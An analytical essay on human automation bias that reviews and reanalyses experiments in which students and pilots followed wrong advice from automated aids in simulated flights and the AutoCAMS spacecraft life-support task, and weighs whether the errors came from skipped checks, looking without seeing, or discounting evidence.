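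Crews using a paper checklist have to check the instruments to find out whether each item is true. They can skip this step if an electronic checklist fills in the answers. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that crews who could rely on the system state shown by the checklist would gather less information.

They concluded the same about crews who carried out the steps from memory, without a computer. A well-drilled routine may be enough to make people stop looking, and in that respect a reliable aid may be more like a habit than an authority.

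### Gauges that were always right

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing the same simulated flight with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students each did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving circle, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges, pressing another button when a pointer went into the red. A pointer returned to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. Half the students also had an automated aid that displayed each event in a corner of the screen, with instructions for responding.

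There were 100 events over eight flights. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers told the students who used the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. All of these students remembered afterwards that the gauges were accurate, so any who noticed a conflict between the aid and the gauges knew that the gauges were right.

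The aided students missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%). (Elsewhere in her report Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but her averages give 59%.) The researchers counted a miss only when a student did not respond at all, so the 3% excludes wrong responses. On the 88 routine events, the unaided students were correct only 82% of the time.

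The 65% commission rate is the share of wrong instructions that the aided students obeyed, an average of 3.92 out of six each. The share of students who obeyed at least one was higher, at 38 of the 39 in the analysis. Nine obeyed all six, but ten obeyed no more than two.

Students without an aid had no false instructions to obey, so the experiment has no direct comparison for commission errors, but we can estimate one from the averages. The unaided students got 83.68 of the 100 events right on average, including 71.85 routine events and 5.82 unannounced ones. That leaves about six, so they seem to have correctly handled nearly all the events on which the aid misled the other students.

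Across the whole session, the aided students still did better, getting 88.67 out of 100 events right. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

Commission errors were more common than omission errors, which is odd because a wrong instruction at least directs people to the gauge that would expose it. If poor vigilance were the only problem, people should have made fewer errors when the automation gave a wrong instruction than when it failed to alert them. It seems that people either followed the instruction without checking the gauge or trusted it over what the gauge showed.

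### Not checking, not seeing or discounting

The 1999 experiment can't show whether the students didn't check the gauge, didn't take it in or discounted it, because they would have pressed the same button in each case. All four gauges were in plain view throughout, so there was no log of what anyone consulted, and the researchers didn't track the students' eyes. The same uncertainty applies to the pilots and the engine fire. The pilots did explain their actions, but their accounts turned out to be partly false.

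Skitka tried to separate failing to check the evidence from discounting it by giving people both the automated advice and the evidence against it. In the first of three written scenarios, 70 students imagined piloting an aircraft after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in one engine, but the gauges showed that engine as normal and the other as failing. The students then chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, such as 50% for one and 80% for the other.

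Students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). The average was −0.01 in a scenario about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear power plant. When one source was more reliable than the other, most students followed the better one. Skitka concluded that people don't discount gauges once they know what the gauges show, so commission errors probably come from failing to check them.

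This inference is reasonable, but a questionnaire is very different from a cockpit. Stating the reliabilities may have removed any tendency to discount evidence, because students could compare 50% with 80% with little need for an opinion about computers. The average also hides a split in the aircraft scenario, where one cluster of students somewhat favoured the gauges and the other somewhat favoured the computer. The design also rules out looking without seeing, because the students had read the gauge readings on paper and answered questions to prove they had understood them.

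The other two scenarios showed a kind of discounting that Skitka had suspected. In each, one source recommended an action and the other implied that nothing was wrong. When the nuclear plant's computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges looked normal, the students followed the computer in about 68% of their choices. When the gauges indicated a shutdown and the computer reported no problem, they followed the gauges in about 69%. The students usually set aside evidence they had just read that no action was needed, whether it came from the computer or the gauges.

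The false fire warning was also a prompt to act, while the other instruments implied that no action was needed. Some of the pilots may have shut down the engine because that felt safer than waiting, and they might have done the same if a gauge had raised the alarm. Testing this would require a flight on which a single gauge indicated a fire while the alerting system gave no warning. Acting on the weaker evidence is also not obviously irrational when inaction could release radioactivity, as it could in half of the power plant choices.

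In her later *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), Mosier attributes many, if not most, errors of judgment in electronic cockpits to a failure to notice that one indication doesn't fit the rest. Her best-known example is an Airbus A320 that flew into a mountain near Strasbourg. The pilots are believed to have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. They entered "-33", but in the active mode this meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. On this account, the crew never became aware of a conflict, so they did not weigh the conflicting information and reject it. Her account covers both incomplete cross-checking and looking at an indication without seeing what it shows.

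### Accountability, instructions and a second pair of eyes

If people fail to check because they don't bother, giving them a reason to check should help. In the 1998 experiment, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance and found no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them.

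That second result came from an analysis done after the fact, and the researchers had not randomly assigned the feeling of accountability, so conscientious pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. The lack of an effect from the researchers' instruction is easier to explain, since a professional pilot is already responsible for the aircraft and a few words from an experimenter may add little.

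Students start with less at stake. In an experiment published in 2000, the same research group held students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability reduced errors, which probably would not have happened if the students had no attention to spare.

Other remedies mostly failed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested several at once in another experiment from 2000, using the same simulated flight. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, others heard that they had to, and a third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

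Neither the prompt nor the second person made a difference. Students who were told that they must verify obeyed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 obeyed by those who were told only that they could. Students who had learned about the errors obeyed 2.59, a real improvement but still 43%. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

The word "Verify" appeared on both correct and incorrect instructions, so it didn't help students tell when to be careful, and people soon stop reading a label like that. Similarly, a student ordered to verify could comply by glancing at the gauge each time, expecting to see what the aid had announced.

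Knowing about the errors perhaps led students to look for a gauge that contradicted the aid. This would explain why the knowledge helped when the aid gave a wrong instruction but not when it gave none. The training may also have made students warier of the aid in general, in which case they may have ignored some good instructions along with the bad ones.

While the pilot flew and pressed the buttons, the co-pilot was supposed to help watch the display but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Real co-pilots have other work too, so the setup was reasonably realistic, but it was a poor test of what an undistracted checker could do. In a parallel simulator study at NASA, two-person crews of real pilots also made these errors, although that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

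People may monitor less carefully when they share the job, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. A pilot with an automated aid and a co-pilot can leave the gauges to either one.

### Saving effort or running out of attention

Aviation Today quotes Skitka and colleagues as writing that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort". On this explanation, people have attention to spare but don't use it to check the gauges. The rival explanation is that other tasks have used up their attention.

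The joystick tracking task in the 1999 experiment helps to choose between these explanations. It ran continuously and demanded more constant attention than anything else on the screen. Tracking did not differ significantly between students with an aid and those without one, so the attention that the aided students withdrew from the gauges evidently brought no benefit. If they had neglected the gauges because tracking needed their full attention, they should have tracked better with the aid.

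The unaided students had the same joystick, map and gauges but no automated announcements. They missed only 3% of the events, while the aided students missed 41% of the same events, and their tracking was not significantly worse. So an ordinary student had enough attention for both jobs, and the aided students lacked a reason to use theirs. A shortage of capacity would also not easily explain why a lesson about commission errors reduced them by a third without lightening the work.

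Commission errors were also more common among students who found the task easy. This again suggests that students followed the aid to save effort more than because they were overloaded, although doing what the aid says without checking would itself make the task feel easier.

The case has weak points. Tracking scores vary a lot from person to person, which could hide a small benefit. The unaided students' score of 82% on routine events suggests that the three tasks were not easy to do together. Aided and unaided students also reported the same effort, which doesn't fit well with a theory about saving effort. But the effort questions were about trying to track better and respond faster, and someone can try hard to press a button quickly without checking that it is the right one.

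Limited attention probably still matters, because competing tasks make each check more costly, as the gauge experiments of 1993 suggest.

Neither explanation requires the students to have thought highly of the aid. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical paper by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), distinguishes a "cognitive heuristic" account from an "overtrust" account. If overtrust means overrating the aid's accuracy, the students in the 1999 study did not overtrust it on average. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time when it gave an instruction, while the true figure was 94%, and they still followed it against gauges they knew to be infallible.

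The differences between individual students fit the overtrust account a little better. Those who guessed that the aid gave more wrong instructions obeyed fewer of them. Skitka reverses this in the summary, reporting that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the students were estimating how often it failed. However, the checking may have produced the distrust, because a student who checks the gauges will catch more of the aid's mistakes and so estimate a higher number.

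Students could save effort and still score well. A student who obeyed every instruction without looking at a gauge or the map would have got 88 of 100 events right. The aided students, with whatever checking they did, averaged 88.67, and the unaided students, who watched everything themselves, averaged 83.68.

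## How much checking is enough in a simulated spacecraft

It is hard to say that the aided students in the 1999 flight experiment checked too little without first working out how much checking the task warranted.

In 2000, Moray and Inagaki objected to research on complacency on the grounds that operators with several things to watch cannot watch all of them all the time, and that it makes sense to look rarely at a machine that rarely fails. Suppose an operator should ideally look at a gauge once a minute, and a fault shows on it for ten seconds. An operator who keeps to this schedule will miss five faults out of six, but he is not complacent, because he looks as often as he should. To prove complacency, a researcher needs to know how often the operator looked and how often he ought to have looked, and the gauge experiments of 1993 had established neither. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an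 article about safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki as writing that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate how often people should check automation. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. The strategy with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was, contrary to the intuition that more reliable automation needs less checking. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation used strategies with higher penalties than necessary, but they became more efficient over time. The paper argues that this does not fit complacency, which one would expect to grow as people get used to the automation. However,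 people could have been complacent from the start and improved with practice, and different penalties might have produced a different best strategy.

### The AutoCAMS task

A research group at the Berlin Institute of Technology took up the objection with a task called AutoCAMS, which simulates the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within target ranges. They run automatically until a fault occurs, such as a valve leaking, blocking or sticking open, or a sensor failing.

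When the system detects a fault, a master alarm comes on and an automated aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) displays a diagnosis. In the 2008 experiments it also listed the steps for dealing with the fault, which the operator carried out by hand. The main step is to choose a repair order from a menu and send it. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the affected subsystem manually. After that, the fault is gone if the diagnosis was right. Otherwise, the operator has to find the real fault while still controlling the subsystem.

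Operators can check a diagnosis against the raw data, which are tank levels, gas flow rates and graphs of the past four minutes. Each reading is hidden until the operator clicks on the tank, flow meter or graph, and it disappears again after ten seconds. The computer logs every click.

Operators also have two secondary tasks. They must record a reading every minute (the carbon dioxide level, in the later version) and click on a connection symbol as fast as possible whenever it appears, once or twice a minute.

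The participants were engineering students who had never used AutoCAMS. They spent their first session, about four hours, learning to find and manage faults without the aid, and were introduced to it on a later day. Without this training, an experiment could hardly distinguish people who did not bother to check from people who did not know how. The researchers also told participants that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it.

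### Scoring a check

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey replied to Moray and Inagaki in 2008. They listed in advance the readings an operator has to open to verify each diagnosis. This list is a normative model, a standard of how much checking the task requires. The verification score is the share of the listed readings that the operator opened before sending the repair order. If a diagnosis requires two tank levels and two flow rates, an operator who opens both tank levels and one flow rate scores 75%.

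This answers much of the objection, because the score measures how much operators check, not whether they catch the error. An operator who opens half the readings scores 50% either way. Operators get a score for every diagnosis, including the correct ones, so researchers can see who checks thoroughly long before the aid makes a mistake.

But a score of 75% does not mean that the operator will catch 75% of wrong diagnoses. Similar faults share symptoms, so the first three readings may fit both the aid's diagnosis and the real fault, and only the fourth would distinguish them. For a different pair of faults, the first reading might be enough. The score also leaves out anything the operator looked at before the alarm, even if he remembers it. And some operators opened everything on the list and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

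The score also depends on what the researchers put on the list. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used two lists for the same task. The shorter list contained only the readings needed to verify the diagnosis, and the longer one added other useful ones. Participants worked with the aid for three 40-minute blocks, and it was right every time until the very end. Over the three blocks, they opened fewer and fewer of the readings on the longer list but kept opening about 93.5% of the necessary ones. This suggests that they had learned which readings they could do without, although the longer list alone would have made them look increasingly complacent.

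### Wrong diagnoses during training

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested 24 people. Some of them received wrong diagnoses from the aid during training, while the others were only told that it could fail. In the test that followed, the people who had received wrong diagnoses checked the aid more thoroughly.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis in the test itself, and five participants (21%) followed it. According to Manzey and colleagues, people who made this error had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly.

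Five errors are too few to estimate how many errors the training prevented. The evidence for its effect on checking is stronger, because the researchers chose which participants would receive wrong diagnoses.

Both groups knew that the aid could fail, so that knowledge alone cannot explain why one group checked more. People can't learn from a general warning how often to expect a failure, but they can roughly estimate it when they have just seen several wrong diagnoses. They may also recall a failure they experienced more easily than a sentence in the instructions.

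People who had met wrong diagnoses in training became more careful about the aid's diagnoses, but not about faults it might have missed. In a 2006 report on this kind of training, the same three researchers found that these people did not look at the readings more often while the aid was reporting no fault.

### Faults that the aid did not announce

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tried the opposite kind of training. They recruited 24 students but excluded one from the analysis for not following the fault-detection procedure. Each student dealt with ten faults during training. The aid announced all ten to half of the students but failed to announce two to the rest. The experimenter gave the second group feedback after each training unit to make sure they knew about the missed faults. Every diagnosis the aid gave was correct.

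The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid diagnosed 11 of them correctly, including the first nine. It gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

The students who had met unannounced faults in training looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, making 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 in the other group. This helped them at the tenth fault, which only 18% of them missed, compared with 80% of the other group. At the thirteenth, the figures were 18% and 22%. The second group had apparently learned from a single unannounced fault during the test what the first had learned in training.

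None of this made the students more careful about the diagnoses. Both groups opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, and there was no difference between them in how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Overall, 74% did so, or 17 of the 23. (Manzey and colleagues later gave the figure as 75%, which would be 18 of the original 24.)

About 80% of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the relevant readings. Incomplete checks were common anyway, so that figure alone is weak evidence that they caused the error. The comparison with the students who rejected the diagnosis is more informative. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the students who later rejected the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. The two groups therefore differed in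 how much they checked before the aid made an error.

The students who opened few readings may also have understood the system less well. Somebody who has forgotten which flow rate matters probably won't open it, and will be worse at recognising a wrong diagnosis even with all the readings available. The first session was meant to prevent this, but people don't all learn equally well in four hours. The difference between 49% and 89% could reflect what the students knew as well as how carefully they checked.

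Lack of time is a less likely explanation. The students who opened 89% of the readings had the same alarms and two secondary tasks as everyone else, so at least some people could check almost everything while doing the other work. Others may have been slower or found the secondary tasks harder.

It is unclear why 74% followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment and only 21% in the other. Some participants in the other experiment had met wrong diagnoses in training, which should have helped them. But even if they made up half of the 24 participants and all five errors came from the other half, the rate among people who had never met a wrong diagnosis would be five in 12, or 42%, which is still far below 74%. Perhaps one wrong diagnosis was harder to recognize as wrong than the other, and with samples this small some of the difference may be chance. Neither percentage is a good estimate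 of how often people follow wrong advice in general.

The results of the two kinds of training together give Moray and Inagaki some support. People who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully, and people who had encountered unannounced faults watched more closely when there was no alarm. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable because operators can then tell an aid's reliable functions from its unreliable ones. By the time the wrong diagnosis appeared, the aid had twice failed to announce a fault during the test, but each student had seen it give about 20 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones. A student who stopped checking its diagnoses was therefore following the evidence, though against the researchers' warning.

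### The price of a check

The score measures how complete a check was, not whether a complete check was worth making. The usual rule is to check when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, outweighs the time and effort of checking.

For AutoCAMS, we can roughly estimate when checking is worth the time. A wrong repair order wastes about 60 seconds. The operator then has to find the real fault by hand, but so does an operator who catches the error. In the 2012 experiment, people with an aid took between 21 and 28 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order. That includes reading the diagnosis and sending the order, so we assume the check itself takes 15 seconds. In the test with the unannounced faults, the aid gave 12 diagnoses, of which one was wrong. Checking all 12 therefore takes three minutes and saves one. With these numbers, checking is worth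 the time only if more than one diagnosis in four is wrong.

This calculation counts only time, but on a real spacecraft a minute spent on the wrong repair could also be a minute of falling oxygen. If the operator considers that minute as bad as losing an hour, skipping the check is equivalent to losing an average of 300 seconds per diagnosis, and checking is worthwhile as long as the aid is wrong more than once in 240 diagnoses. Under this assumption, the student who opens 49% of the readings is being reckless, even though that amount of checking is sensible when only time counts.

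The students were pretending to be in the second situation but were really closer to the first. Bahner and colleagues paid them €40 for completing the study, and no astronaut was going to suffocate. Some students surely took the simulation seriously, and the researchers thought that people who had worked hard to master the task would be motivated by it. But we don't know how bad a mistake seemed to each student, and the result of the calculation depends almost entirely on that.

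The same rule applies to each reading separately. Suppose that ten diagnoses in 100 are wrong, and that the first three of the four readings expose eight of them. Of the 92 diagnoses that still look right, two (about 2%) are wrong. If an error wastes 60 seconds, opening the fourth reading saves 1.3 seconds on average, which is less time than it takes to click on it and read it. If an error wastes an hour, the fourth reading saves 78 seconds. An operator who scores 75% by opening three of the four readings might therefore be careless, or might have rightly judged that the fourth would take more time than it saved.

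People seem to check less when checking takes more work. Manzey and colleagues compared faults of different complexity. When two readings were enough to verify the diagnosis, people opened 97.6% of them. When they needed three or four, the share fell to 93.1%. The hardest faults also required two interventions in the system, and people completed 91.1% of the steps. The drop is small, and part of it may come from forgetting a longer procedure. People who weigh the effort of a check against its benefit would show this drop, but so would people who just dislike effort, so the result does little to show which explanation is right.

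### Can we rule out a rational strategy?

The best argument against calling partial checking a rational strategy is that the researchers had told people to check. Reichenbach and colleagues, who used the same task, warned participants always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it. If cross-checking is part of the job, participants don't get to decide whether it is worthwhile, and anyone who opens only half the readings is not following the instruction. The instruction thus provides the standard for enough checking that Moray and Inagaki found missing.

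This is a good reason to call the checking insufficient, but the participants may still have been following a rational strategy. People routinely ignore instructions that are more trouble than they are worth, and many are right to, at least from their own point of view. A driver who is told to read the whole manual of a rental car and doesn't may still have made a reasonable choice. In the experiments, many participants checked less than they had been told to, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. The same would be true of people who had correctly calculated that a wrong repair in a simulation hardly matters.

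An experiment could rule it out by setting the costs. The researchers would tell participants how often the aid is wrong, pay them for each correct repair, and deduct money for wrong repairs and for time. They could then calculate which readings are worth opening and see whether participants open them. If participants skipped readings that would have earned them money, it would be fair to call them complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

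However, the objection is weaker in one respect for diagnoses than for gauges. Watching a gauge closely enough to catch every fault could take up the whole shift, but a diagnosis only needs checking when the alarm comes on. Twelve checks of 15 seconds each would take three minutes of a 100-minute test. Most of the students could probably have spared that time, even if they may have had little to gain from checking.

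## What operators had seen when they accepted a wrong diagnosis

In the AutoCAMS experiment with unannounced faults, three or four students opened every relevant reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues could not tell from the mouse clicks what these students had noticed. The same research group later ran two experiments relevant to this question, which Manzey and colleagues report.

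### A fault that unaided students could diagnose

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Fourteen students never had an aid. The other 42 worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had an aid in the middle three. They formed three groups of 14, and each group's aid had a different degree of automation (how much of the work a system does). One aid only named the fault. Another also listed the steps for dealing with it. The third carried out those steps itself as soon as the student confirmed the diagnosis.

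Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row. The fourth block then ended with a seventh fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. This was the first error the students had seen the aid make. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

The fault was therefore not too hard for people with this training. The gap between the groups is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the aid made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2 times in 100 (Fisher's exact test).

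The unaided students' extra practice can explain only part of the gap. By then they had diagnosed 24 faults by hand that day, and the aided students only six. In the first block, before they had an aid, the aided students got about 84% of their diagnoses right. At that rate, about seven of the 42 would have misdiagnosed the critical fault on their own, compared with the 18 who followed the aid. In the fifth block they diagnosed faults by hand about as accurately as in the first, and faster, so they had not lost the skill by using the aid.

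Overload is an even weaker explanation for why students accepted a wrong diagnosis. Students with an aid rated their workload lower than students without one, and those with the most automated aid also got better at recording the carbon dioxide level on time. The unaided students had more to do, and only one of them misdiagnosed the fault.

Six students followed the wrong diagnosis with the simplest aid, seven with the middle one and five with the most automated one, although Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors with more automation. With 14 students in each group, the study could have detected only a very large difference, so the degree of automation may still matter. It did affect checking of the hardest faults, where students with the most automated aid opened the readings but tended to leave out the interventions that a full check required. They may have got out of the habit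 of intervening because their aid normally did it all for them.

### Time spent on each reading

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped at least one necessary reading and 11 (61%) had opened them all. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, had earlier described the split as half and half, and Reichenbach and colleagues wrote the same year that up to 50% of such errors followed a complete check. The disagreement is less serious than it looks, because moving two students from the second group to the first would make the split even.

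The students who caught the error had not opened a significantly larger share of the necessary readings than those who missed it. In the experiment with unannounced faults, by contrast, the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had been opening far more readings all along. Nearly all the students in the new experiment opened nearly all the readings, so the two groups could not differ much in how many they opened.

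Manzey and colleagues calculated the average time each student spent per reading opened. While the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent about as long per reading as those who would miss it. When the aid was wrong, only the students who caught the error slowed down, and they did so sharply.

The researchers inferred that the students who slowed down had noticed a conflict and were investigating it, while the others had not noticed one. They argued that the others were unlikely to have discounted the evidence, because a student who sees a flow rate that rules out the diagnosis and still decides to believe the aid should at least hesitate. They also cited a 2008 study of pilots by Schriver, Morrow, Wickens and Talleur, in which experts gave more attention to the relevant cues when something had failed, and more attention was associated with better decisions.

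The students who followed the aid were no slower than usual, which is the more informative half of this contrast. We can learn very little from the longer times of the students who caught the error. The researchers analysed the period from the alarm to the first repair order. A student who rejected the diagnosis had to work out what was really wrong before sending an order, whereas a student who accepted it already knew which order to send. The students who caught the error would therefore have taken longer whatever the others had noticed.

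Even that is an average over the whole group, including the seven students with incomplete checks. If two of the 18 had noticed the contradiction, thought about it for an extra three seconds per reading, and then sided with the aid, the average would have risen by a third of a second, which an experiment of this size would probably not detect. A student might also dismiss a reading quickly ("that gauge is always odd") and lose no time. So the result makes it unlikely that most of these students deliberated and overruled the evidence, but a few may have.

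If the students who missed the error had gradually stopped paying attention to the readings, we might expect them to have clicked through them faster than the others before the failure, but they did not. Perhaps time per reading is too crude a measure to detect a wandering mind, since a reading stays up for ten seconds whether or not anyone thinks about it. Or perhaps most of the students were checking half-attentively by then, and only some happened to notice the odd value.

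Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people are more prone to these errors than others. If so, it would make sense to find those people and train them. But if everyone checks in the same half-attentive way and has, say, a 57% chance of noticing a wrong diagnosis, then the students who caught the error were mostly lucky and might miss another one. An experiment with one failure per person can't show which explanation is right, because a careful student and a lucky one would both have caught the only error they saw.

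### Stopping the simulation at the decision

Manzey and colleagues did not consider the timing data conclusive, so in the second experiment they asked students directly what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues first reported this experiment in 2010.

The 88 engineering students all used the most automated aid. After the usual training without the aid, they had to pass a 45-minute test on a second day to take part. On the third day they worked with the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis, which came after either five or 20 correct ones. Half of them had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the very start, which made them less likely to follow the later one. The researchers told everyone to expect five 30-minute blocks but ended the session after one or four, so the students could not guess which fault would be the last.

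As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the program stopped and the student filled in a questionnaire. The questions covered the diagnosis the aid had proposed, the readings the student had opened to verify it, and the critical relations between those readings. The relations matter because an operator often has to compare two readings to tell similar faults apart.

The researchers then compared the answers with the log and sorted the errors into incomplete checks, looking-but-not-seeing and discounting.

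Only 11 of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened every necessary reading. Of the five who had, three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. It had been much lower, but it would have been standard if the aid had been right. A fourth student could not report a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth reported all the contradictory information correctly but could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

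Six of the errors came from incomplete checks, four from looking at the evidence without seeing it, and one from discounting it. Manzey and colleagues concluded that withdrawn attention explained the vast majority of the errors. They believed the four students who looked without seeing had kept doing the checks they were trained to do but no longer gave them much thought.

Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed the recall test, so the questions were answerable. Four of the five who followed the diagnosis failed. If recall were unrelated to following the diagnosis, a difference this large would occur only about once in 5,000 times, by Fisher's exact test. Three of the four who followed the diagnosis and failed the test reported something false, while the fourth only left something out. If we count him as having passed, three of the five failed, and a difference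 that large would still occur by chance less than once in 250 times.

The published wording leaves some doubt about whether the researchers held both groups to the same standard. They say that the four students among the 77 could not recall all the necessary readings they had opened, while three of the students who followed the aid gave a false value for a reading. Forgetting that you opened a gauge is not quite the same as getting its value wrong. Still, the standard for the 77 would have to have been much more lenient to explain a difference this large.

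### How much of the problem is skipped checks

The share of errors that followed a complete check varied a good deal between the experiments with this task.

| Experiment | Students who met the wrong diagnosis | Followed it | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced faults | 23 | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
| Three degrees of automation | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
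| Simulation stopped at the decision | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

Much of this variation probably comes from how much people checked. In the experiment with unannounced faults, students opened only 60% of the relevant readings on average, so there were few complete checks that could go wrong. In the other two experiments, students opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. When almost everyone makes a complete check, most errors will come after complete checks, even if such checks are fairly safe. The proportions therefore depend on the instructions, the training and the effort that a check takes, and would differ in another control room.

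Some of the six students who skipped readings may also have discounted a contradiction in the ones they opened, but the published results do not include their answers about those readings.

The table gives an upper limit on how many errors compulsory checking could prevent. If the aid had accepted a confirmation only after the user had opened every necessary reading, this could have prevented at most 13 of the 29 errors in the last two experiments, because the other 16 students had already opened everything. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because some of the 13 would have opened the missing reading only to be able to confirm the diagnosis, and could easily have overlooked what it showed.

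### Memory after the decision

A student who fails the recall test may have taken in the reading and then forgotten it. People can forget a number within seconds if they see no reason to remember it, so this is possible even though the students had little time to forget. In the first experiment, students with the same aid took about 21 seconds on average to get from the alarm to the correct repair order, and the check involves only a few readings.

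The 77 students who rejected the diagnosis remembered the low nitrogen flow, but they had good reason to. It was the evidence that the aid was wrong, and they had probably gone back over it while looking for the real fault. It would be fairer to compare the five with students who had just accepted a correct diagnosis after a complete check, because the readings would have been as unremarkable to those students as they apparently were to the five. If a third of those students also got a reading wrong, we could not infer from a wrong answer that someone had checked inattentively. The researchers did not collect this baseline because they stopped the simulation only after the wrong diagnosis.

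Forgetting is a weaker objection to the other inference, that these students did not discount the evidence. A student who noticed that the flow ruled out the diagnosis would have been startled, and so unlikely to forget it within half a minute. If a student forgot the reading, he had probably not recognised that it contradicted the diagnosis. In that case he still accepted the diagnosis without noticing the conflict, though we don't know whether he had read the number.

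The three false reports are harder to explain by forgetting alone. These students gave a definite answer that fitted the aid's diagnosis, rather than saying they couldn't remember the flow.

It is unclear when the false belief formed, as with the pilots' phantom memories of an engine fire. A student may have misread the flow, or not taken it in and later inferred the value from the diagnosis. Both would be looking-but-not-seeing. But the student may also have seen that the flow was low, sided with the aid, and later misremembered the flow to fit the decision.

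The method makes this last possibility a little more likely. The simulation stopped without warning straight after the student's decision, well before the announced end, and he then got a questionnaire about how he had checked the diagnosis. He might have suspected that he had made a mistake and described the check in a way that made his decision look reasonable. He could have done this without lying, because if he was unsure what the flow had been, he might have been tempted to give the answer that justified his decision.

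Researchers could test this by stopping the simulation earlier, after the student has closed the last reading but before he has decided. A false report at that point could not be meant to justify a decision he had made, though he might already be leaning towards one. But the questions would make him think about the readings, so the researchers could no longer find out what he would have decided by himself. They could still stop a random half of the students before the decision and the other half after it, and compare how often each half reported a standard flow. If false reports were just as common before the decision, students could not have been making them up to fit it.

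### Reading a number and knowing what it means

The other rival explanation is that the students misunderstood the readings. A student who had forgotten the standard nitrogen flow could read a low value correctly and think it normal. He would then report a standard flow, as the three students did, even though he had noticed the value and remembered it. Similarly, the student who could not report the relation between two readings may have looked at both without knowing that he was supposed to compare them.

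Manzey and colleagues thought misunderstanding was unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. Their argument is stronger for the second experiment than for the first because of the test on the second day, but students who pass a test can still misdiagnose faults. All the students in the first experiment had passed a written test about the faults, and those working without the aid still misdiagnosed about 9% of them in the second, third and fourth blocks.

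The second experiment had no unaided group. If its students were no better than the unaided students in the first experiment, about eight of the 88 would have misdiagnosed the critical fault without an aid. Eleven followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, so some of them might have made the same mistake on their own.

This calculation has limits. A student who misdiagnoses a fault alone could choose any of several wrong answers, not always the one the aid proposed. It is also easier to notice that a reading does not fit a given diagnosis than to find the right diagnosis. Among the 44 students who had not encountered an earlier wrong diagnosis, nine followed the aid, compared with the four we would expect at a rate of 9%. Still, the calculation shows that automation may not have caused all four cases of looking-but-not-seeing, since people also misread gauges without an aid.

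The first experiment is good evidence that the aid caused errors, because it had an unaided group and found a large gap between the aided and unaided students on the same fault. But the researchers could only guess from the timing what the students had noticed. The second experiment used a questionnaire to ask what students had noticed, but it had no unaided group, so it cannot show how many of the errors the aid caused. A single experiment with both would have been more convincing than either. Unaided students could have answered the same questions about the same readings, which would have shown how often people misreport a nitrogen flow when no diagnosis has influenced what they expect.

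### What can be learned from 11 errors

The split of six, four and one comes from very few people. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with a result. If we treat the 11 errors as a random sample of such errors on this task, the intervals are 23% to 83% for incomplete checks, 11% to 69% for looking but not seeing, and 0.2% to 41% for discounting. These ranges overlap so much that we cannot tell from this experiment which of the three is the most common.

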